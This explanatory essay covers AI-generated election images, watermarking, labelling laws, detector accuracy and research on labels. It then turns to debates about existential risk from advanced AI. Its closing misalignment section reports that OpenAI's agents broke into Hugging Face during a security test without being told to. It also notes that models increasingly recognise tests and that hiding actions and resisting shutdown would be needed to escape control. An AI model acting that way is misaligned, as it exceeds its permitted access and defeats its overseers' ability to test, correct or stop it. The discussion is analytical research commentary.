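Google DeepMind's SynthID hides its watermark in the pixels. One neural network changes the colours across the whole picture, too slightly for people to see, and another learns to recognise the pattern. Developers train the two together, damaging the marked pictures, for example by cropping or compressing them, before they reach the second network. The first network therefore learns to make a pattern the second can still find.

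The two methods work well together. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* explains that SynthID's hidden signal can survive screenshots and other changes, while the attached record can hold more information. But heavier alterations can destroy the signal, and Indicator, a publication about online deception, noted in May 2026 that some websites already claimed to remove it.

Indicator also reported that OpenAI, the South Korean company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs were adopting SynthID. This mattered because a watermark used only by Google could not have identified anything made with ChatGPT. Google made its checking tool available in its search products as well as in Gemini, and OpenAI launched a public website that checks whether a picture came from its own tools.

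These checks can settle some cases quickly. In October 2026, a picture circulated showing the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in front of a whiteboard plan that mentioned Spain. Lead Stories reported in *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026) that an online tool traced it to OpenAI's generator. Without a mark, the fact-checkers would have had to rely on the absence of news reports and any mistakes in the picture.

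If the tool had found nothing, the picture could still have come from another company's generator. Neither C2PA nor SynthID covers a generator that doesn't take part, and no company can make sure that an open-weight image model adds a mark. People who want to deceive have the strongest reason to use such generators, so harmful fakes are probably much less likely to carry a mark than AI-made pictures in general.

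A mark also shows only that someone used AI, not that the picture is misleading. If somebody sharpens a real photograph with an AI tool, checkers might identify it as AI-made, which would give anyone embarrassed by the photograph an excuse to call it fake.

For the mark to work, social media sites also have to show it to their users. EconoTimes reports that Meta labels AI-made material partly by reading C2PA records. But when *The Washington Post* uploaded a fake video with such a record to eight platforms in October 2025, only one told viewers it wasn't real.

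### Chatbots that don't look for the marks

People increasingly ask chatbots whether a picture is real, and the answers are often wrong. When the Brennan Center showed chatbots the fakes from its tests, most misjudged them, even pictures they had generated themselves. Norden told Hendrix that some chatbots linked the fakes to real events or credited them to real photographers. Full Fact found that Grok and one version of Gemini described a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as a real photograph.

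A chatbot can't recognise pictures it has made, because it keeps no general memory of those it made for other people. When somebody uploads a picture, the chatbot usually receives the visible content without the attached record, and it can't read a hidden watermark without the special detector. It has to guess from the picture's appearance, and it often states the guess with confidence.

The Brennan Center tested chatbots again after California's AI Transparency Act took effect, and they still failed at spotting AI-generated images. The law should have made this easier. Since 2 August 2026 it has required large AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in the pictures their generators make and to offer a free tool that detects it. Ahmed (2026) explains in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most of the chatbots weren't looking for these disclosures.

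Norden said that Gemini was the only chatbot in the test that read the attached data, and that this improved its answers. It also became less certain, telling users what the data showed and advising them to look for other evidence. The other companies could probably copy this fairly easily. Until they do, a person who asks a chatbot about a fake picture may get a confident wrong answer, even though the company that made the picture offers a much better check on a separate website.

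### Labelling laws

Companies' first promises to mark AI-made content were voluntary. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies agreed to work against deceptive AI in that year's elections. Norden told Hendrix that the agreement's website seems to have disappeared and that he knew of no recent reports on progress. Laws in California, the European Union and China now require some of what the companies promised.

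| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for the marking duty on generators already on the market | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden marks | Generators with more than a million monthly users must add them | All generators must add marks that software can read | Generators must put them in the file's attached data |
| Visible labels | Generators must offer them as an option | Professional users must disclose deepfakes | Generators must add them to content that could mislead the public |
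| Social media | Large platforms must look for marks and show them from January 2027 | The AI Act itself sets no such duty | Platforms must check for marks and warn users |

Norden points out that the California law doesn't require companies to make their marks readable by other companies' tools, a gap that the Brennan Center's results illustrate. A voter with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try one checker after another. The 2027 rule for platforms should help, because the voter would no longer need to do the checking, but it covers only marks that follow a widely used standard. The maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

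Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires marks that work across different systems as far as technically possible. Lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give companies four more months to add marks to the output of generators already on the market, and that extension ended on 2 December. It is too early to know how many companies have complied. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is the same as for breaking the Act's rules on the most capable models.

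The European duty to disclose a deepfake doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, who may well be the ones spreading fakes after a disaster. Satire and art need only a discreet disclosure. In both cases, the picture is still supposed to contain the marks that the generator must add.

China's rules go furthest, because they cover the generator, the platform and the person who posts. A user must declare AI-made content when uploading it. The platform then checks the file for a mark. If it finds one, it tells viewers the content is AI-made. If it finds none, but the user has declared the content or the platform's own software detects signs of AI, it labels the content as possibly or probably AI-made. A generator can leave out the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility, but must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

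This approach handles missing marks better than the Californian and European ones do, because it asks platforms to label content that looks AI-made even if it has no mark. But that relies on detectors, which often make mistakes. The approach also gives the government a way to trace who made something, which is much more worrying in a country that punishes political dissent.

### Detecting pictures without a mark

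A detector for unmarked pictures is a classifier trained on large collections of real and AI-made images. It learns small statistical differences in texture, noise and lighting that people don't notice. It outputs a probability, and somebody has to decide how high that must be before a picture counts as AI-made.

Because most pictures are real, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones, as can happen with the classifiers that screen biology requests. Suppose people post 10,000 pictures, 2% of them AI-made, and a detector catches 90% of the AI-made pictures but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It would correctly flag 180 pictures and wrongly flag 490.

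| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Real | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 670 pictures, but only 180 of them (27%) are AI-made. The other 490 are real. A platform that labelled every flagged picture as AI-made would be wrong nearly three times out of four, and could discredit genuine photographs of a war or a protest.

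The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker who looks only at pictures that already seem suspicious. If half of 10,000 suspicious pictures were AI-made, the detector would flag 4,500 of the AI-made pictures and 250 of the real ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. But it would miss a tenth of the AI-made pictures, so the lack of a flag wouldn't prove that a picture is real.

A watermark reader wrongly flags fewer real pictures than an ordinary detector but misses more AI-made ones. If 120 of the original 200 AI-made pictures carried a readable watermark and the reader wrongly flagged one real picture in 100,000, it would find those 120, miss the other 80, and almost certainly flag no real pictures. A platform could reasonably label pictures automatically when it finds a watermark, and use an ordinary detector only to choose which pictures a person should examine.

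Detectors also tend to do worse in practice than in their developers' tests. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. On a standard measure of how well they separated real images from fake ones, the detectors scored 45% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts. A detector's published accuracy may not last long, because new generators leave traces it hasn't learned and compression blurs the traces.

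### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels usually make people believe the labeled content less, even when it is true. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, tested different labels on social media posts with more than 7,500 Americans. Labels that described a post as AI-made reduced people's belief in it and their willingness to share it, whether or not it was misleading.

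Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found much the same for headlines in a 2024 study of nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made readers rate even true headlines as less accurate, including those a person had written. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label saying "false". This is a problem for laws that require labels on everything made with AI, because a harmless illustration gets the same warning as a forged photograph. A label that called a picture misleading would be more useful, but software can't apply it automatically because somebody has to check the claim.

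Viewers can believe a label and still be influenced by what they saw. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos in which someone appeared to confess to wrongdoing. Many participants who had read and accepted a warning that the video was fake still used it when they judged whether the person was guilty. The experiments were small, with a few hundred people each, but the result fits earlier research on how false information keeps influencing people after a correction. It suggests that the small "AI-generated" notice on a campaign advert may not do much to protect the opponent shown in it.

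Labeling an argument as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues told some of 1,601 Americans that a message about a public policy came from an AI. Nearly all of those people believed the label, but the message was just as persuasive as it was without one.

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabeled pictures. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed that when some false headlines carried warnings, people found the false headlines without warnings slightly more believable, which they called the implied truth effect. A reader who sees warnings on some stories may assume that somebody has checked the rest. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing warning no longer implied that a story had passed a check.

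*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), by Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues, surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe and found that AI labels made false claims less credible when the picture was AI-made, as intended. But the labels also made false claims more credible when they were illustrated with real, unlabelled photographs. Old photographs with false captions are one of the most common kinds of visual misinformation, so labels could make them more effective.

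The study didn't measure how large these effects are after months of ordinary scrolling, when people may stop noticing labels. The direction of the effects is still a concern because labelling is so incomplete. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) notes that most of the AI adverts in the 2026 American campaign went unlabelled. If voters learn to expect a label on anything fake, adverts without one could become more convincing. A platform could reduce this risk by telling users that unlabelled pictures haven't passed any check, and by showing a genuine photograph's provenance record when one exists.

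## How do these harms relate to longer-term concerns about advanced AI?

The harms above come from misuse or ordinary mistakes. Many AI researchers worry more about misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. They fear it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which is called an existential risk. In September 2026 this debate reached a much wider public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if they build it without better ways to shape its aims.

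Researchers disagree about how fake pictures and dangerous advice from today's AI relate to the longer-term risks of advanced AI. Some think talk of extinction draws attention away from these present harms. Others see them as the early stage of something worse, or as small harms that could add up to a catastrophe. Still others expect AI to remain a fairly ordinary technology and think society should concentrate on defences outside the models.

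### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Three days later, four researchers known for "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the letter steered the debate towards imaginary digital minds and addressed none of the harm already happening, including the exploitation of workers, data theft, an explosion of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

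They also argued that describing chatbots as powerful minds encourages people to trust them uncritically and shifts the blame from companies to software. The point about blame has some merit, because families who sue over suicides and shootings have to show what OpenAI did wrong, and describing the chatbot as a machine with its own purposes could make that harder.

That June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gave two further reasons. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The image also lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion, excluding other groups.

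*Nature*'s claim about investment is doubtful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success both attracted the investment and frightened people. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly raised a separate objection in *Nature and the machines*, that an influential journal should have considered the consequences of being wrong before telling people to stop discussing a possible catastrophe. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint that attention is limited.

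*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. It reports three online survey experiments run in the first half of 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen and how much it would matter.

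The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance. Participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

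If headlines about extinction distract people from present harms at all, the effect is probably small. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggested distraction but narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which was indistinguishable from no effect. The average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points.

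But survey participants can worry about two things at once without giving anything up, while legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money. The experiments didn't test what either does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi left open. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to five headlines in 2024, which is very different from the months of coverage that followed the warnings of 2026.

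The evidence about institutions is thin. Governments moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomes this shift, on the grounds that resources are limited and other risks are more urgent. Lawmakers have also addressed both catastrophic risks and present harms. California's laws on catastrophic risks and on marking AI-made pictures both took effect in 2026, and the EU's AI Act covers both subjects. Concern about catastrophes didn't prevent the picture-marking law, though the law might have been stronger without that concern.

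People who worry about extinction also have a reason to publicise present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction warnings had not produced lasting public pressure, but that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A test of messages on 1,063 people supported this. If this is right, campaigners for strict rules on advanced AI would benefit from talking about the same harms as Gebru and colleagues do.

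### Is present misuse the start of a rising curve?

On another view, the same request will do more harm as models improve, because the answers will be better. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, took roughly this position on computer crime in an August 2026 open letter. They warned that organisations such as hospitals and water treatment plants had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell security products, and a warning about how powerful AI has become is also a kind of advertisement for the companies that make it. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

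The basic argument doesn't depend on the companies' motives, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year ask a chatbot for help with an attack, the safeguards stop 95% of them, and each of the remaining 50 has a 1% chance of succeeding because of the answer. On average, that adds one attack every two years. If a better model raises the chance to 10%, there will be five extra attacks a year, even though the number of people asking and the share stopped haven't changed. To get back to one every two years, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of the people who ask.

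How quickly a harm grows as models improve depends on what currently limits it. Propagandists mostly lack readers, and better writing doesn't bring a proportional increase in readership. Chatbots already give novices much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon, but it isn't clear that they provide the practical skill. Hackers face fewer obstacles, because a model that can write and run programs can do much of the work itself. We should therefore expect computer crime to get worse sooner than propaganda, and a single forecast for all misuse isn't very informative.

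Defences can improve as well, sometimes with the help of the same models. The rising-curve argument correctly predicts what happens if they don't.

### When the answer isn't on the internet

When an AI system discovers something dangerous, its developer can't argue that the information was already on the internet. Developers often defend a chatbot's dangerous answers that way, as OpenAI did after the Las Vegas explosion. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent it. The company's researchers had found both using Claude Mythos Preview. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used method of encryption. Neither affected any system in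 use, and Anthropic published both.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

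No search engine could have found these weaknesses. If a criminal got hold of a model that could, the baseline (what the criminal could have done without the model) would be close to zero, and almost all of the criminal's success would count as uplift. A company can therefore no longer defend everything a model might tell people by saying "It is all on the internet anyway". That is still a good defence of a chatbot that repeats a textbook, and most known misuse has involved information or skills that other people already had.

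It is more useful to ask how long somebody else would take to make the same discovery. Two companies found such weaknesses in recent months, so a third laboratory could probably do the same, and the joint statement stresses that American laboratories aren't the only ones. A head start of a few months is valuable here because replacement standards already exist. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote after the July results that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is changing its codes anyway. A newly discovered way to make a virus more dangerous would be much harder to defend against, because nothing like those replacement standards would be ready.

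Discoveries of this kind will probably come later in biology than in computing, because biological discoveries are harder to check. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can confirm a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. Experts still need to check subtler results. A model that proposes a new toxin may be wrong, and testing the proposal requires a laboratory.

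Some safeguards are also less useful against discoveries. Filtering the training data can't directly remove a fact that nobody has written down, and a classifier trained on examples of known weapons may not recognise a new one. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### Could small harms add up to a catastrophe?

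In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without superintelligence. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a single extremely capable system abruptly takes over or destroys civilisation. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares the accumulative kind with climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a large total.

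She illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world in 2040. Fakes and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, automation has destroyed 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of deepfakes have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. Countries busy with their own crises can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

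In this story, misinformation makes the response to the blackout fail rather than causing the blackout itself. That is a more plausible way for it to contribute to a catastrophe than by swaying an election. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Dozens of fake videos of Hurricane Melissa circulated, and Jamaicans had to work out which warnings were real just when they most needed them.

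Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This explains why a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent. Countries have recovered from world wars and pandemics, and people who survived the events in her scenario would still have most of the knowledge needed to rebuild.

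The argument also depends on how fast society repairs the damage. Suppose AI adds one unit of damage every year. If people repair half of the outstanding damage each year, the total never exceeds two units. If they repair only 5% a year, it climbs towards 20. Harms therefore don't become catastrophic merely because there are many of them. Most importantly, Kasirzadeh argues that some harms, such as distrust of official information, may slow the repair itself.

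It isn't clear that this is happening. In the survey experiments on the liar's dividend, politicians' false claims of misinformation didn't reduce trust in the media, and conversations with chatbots can weaken conspiracy beliefs. But no experiment has measured the effect of ten years of convincing fakes. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need ways to recognise when accumulated harm is approaching a dangerous level, and computer simulations to test the idea. She also sees no inherent reason to find the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, but without estimates of how likely either is, that is a weak argument for taking them equally seriously.

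Her account weakens the distraction argument. If present harms could build up to an existential catastrophe, someone who works on deepfakes is also working on existential risk, and the two groups have less to disagree about.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024, expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. They set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think society has dealt with dangerous general-purpose technologies before and can mostly use the same methods again.

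On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that the most important defences have to be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for phishing (tricking someone into revealing a password). The model can't refuse all such requests without becoming useless to honest people, but accepting them all helps criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, they recommend screening DNA orders and controlling purchases of materials.

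The phishing example is convincing and applies equally well to most propaganda and many fake pictures. It is less convincing for weapons, because a request for detailed help with a nerve agent looks suspicious in almost any context. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the brittleness of models' refusals probably couldn't be fixed. Anthropic's newer classifiers have since proved very hard to get past. The classifiers are separate from the model's own training, so they don't directly refute that claim, but they show that a company can do more to protect a model it runs itself than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested.

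Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They say Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers didn't expect, which would justify restricting what companies may release. They answer that such restrictions gain a few months at most, since open-weight models soon catch up. They would rather put the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

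Kapoor and Narayanan cite two American precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Defenders have also made good use of software, freely available for years, that finds security flaws faster than any person can. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that teenagers brought down major websites before defences caught up.

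These precedents are a fair guide if AI's abilities grow slowly enough for defences to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for gradual change is mostly about how slowly businesses adopt new tools, and they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. The cryptographic weaknesses are a difficult case for their argument. The solution is the kind of resilience they recommend, but hospitals and power companies often take years to replace old systems, and rivals may find the same weaknesses before then.

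Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it with an asteroid that had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out a collision. They contrast it with nuclear war, because further observation is unlikely to settle whether one will happen. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to creating a category of speculative risks and then giving it low priority. The objection seems right, since astronomers studied the asteroid urgently because they didn't yet know whether it would miss. If research could settle whether catastrophic misalignment is a real risk, that is a reason to fund the research rather than assume the answer will be reassuring.

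### What misuse can tell us about misalignment

A jailbroken model does what its user wants but its developer doesn't, while a misaligned model does what neither of them wants. A model with no aims of its own could therefore be very easy to misuse, and one that refused every dangerous request could still be misaligned.

Today's harms and the longer-term concerns both depend partly on whether training reliably shapes behaviour. Jailbreaks show that a model can refuse thousands of dangerous requests and still answer an oddly worded one, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in situations the developers didn't foresee. This lack of a guarantee is also a central worry about misalignment. But jailbreaks probably exaggerate the problem, because people usually search hard for wording that works, whereas nobody is trying to make a model fail when it does ordinary work.

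Both today's harms and the longer-term risks also depend on whether monitoring catches the failures that training doesn't prevent. When a person misuses a model, the company can look for suspicious accounts, ban users, check identities or call the police, but these measures don't help when nobody asked for the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

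Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to discover such behaviour in low-stakes settings, before they trust a system with anything important. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly steals them, and its owner would switch it off at once. This works only if the test is low-stakes and the system behaves the same way afterwards. The second condition is becoming harder to meet because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Developers have some advantages over a misaligned model that they lack over a criminal, since they can examine its internal workings, retrain it or shut it down.

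Even a complete record of misuse would be a poor basis for predicting misalignment. Chatbots haven't yet contributed to a mass murder, probably in large part because few people want to commit one. The risk from misalignment depends on what the system can do and how closely people supervise it, not on how many people have bad intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting attempts to shut them down.

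### Policies that several sides support

People who disagree about the future of AI often support the same policies now. Gebru and colleagues supported the pause letter's call for watermarks and provenance systems, and wanted companies to disclose what data they trained their models on. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, those who see AI as a normal technology and those who don't both favour transparency, independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Both groups also have reasons to support DNA screening and better computer security, which would help against a criminal, a hostile state or a misaligned system.

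In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk, with three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The two groups had similar short-term expectations and policy priorities, despite very different views of the long term. They agreed mainly about the period before AI can match people at most work, so the overlap may shrink as AI improves.

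Kasirzadeh would combine central oversight of the most advanced systems with a network of bodies that watch for accumulating harm in particular sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the banking system. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept the sector bodies more readily than the central oversight. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that their case against treating AI as exceptional doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

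The clearest disagreement is over restricting the models themselves. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe may want the government to approve each release or ban some open-weight models. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that these powers would keep growing, and that one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could render them useless. But they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI are using their December findings in a similar way, withholding the methods while everyone moves to safer standards.

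Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the US government hasn't taken concrete action even on measures that both sides support. They partly blame a political system in which too many people can block a decision. Protecting thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies takes money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies.
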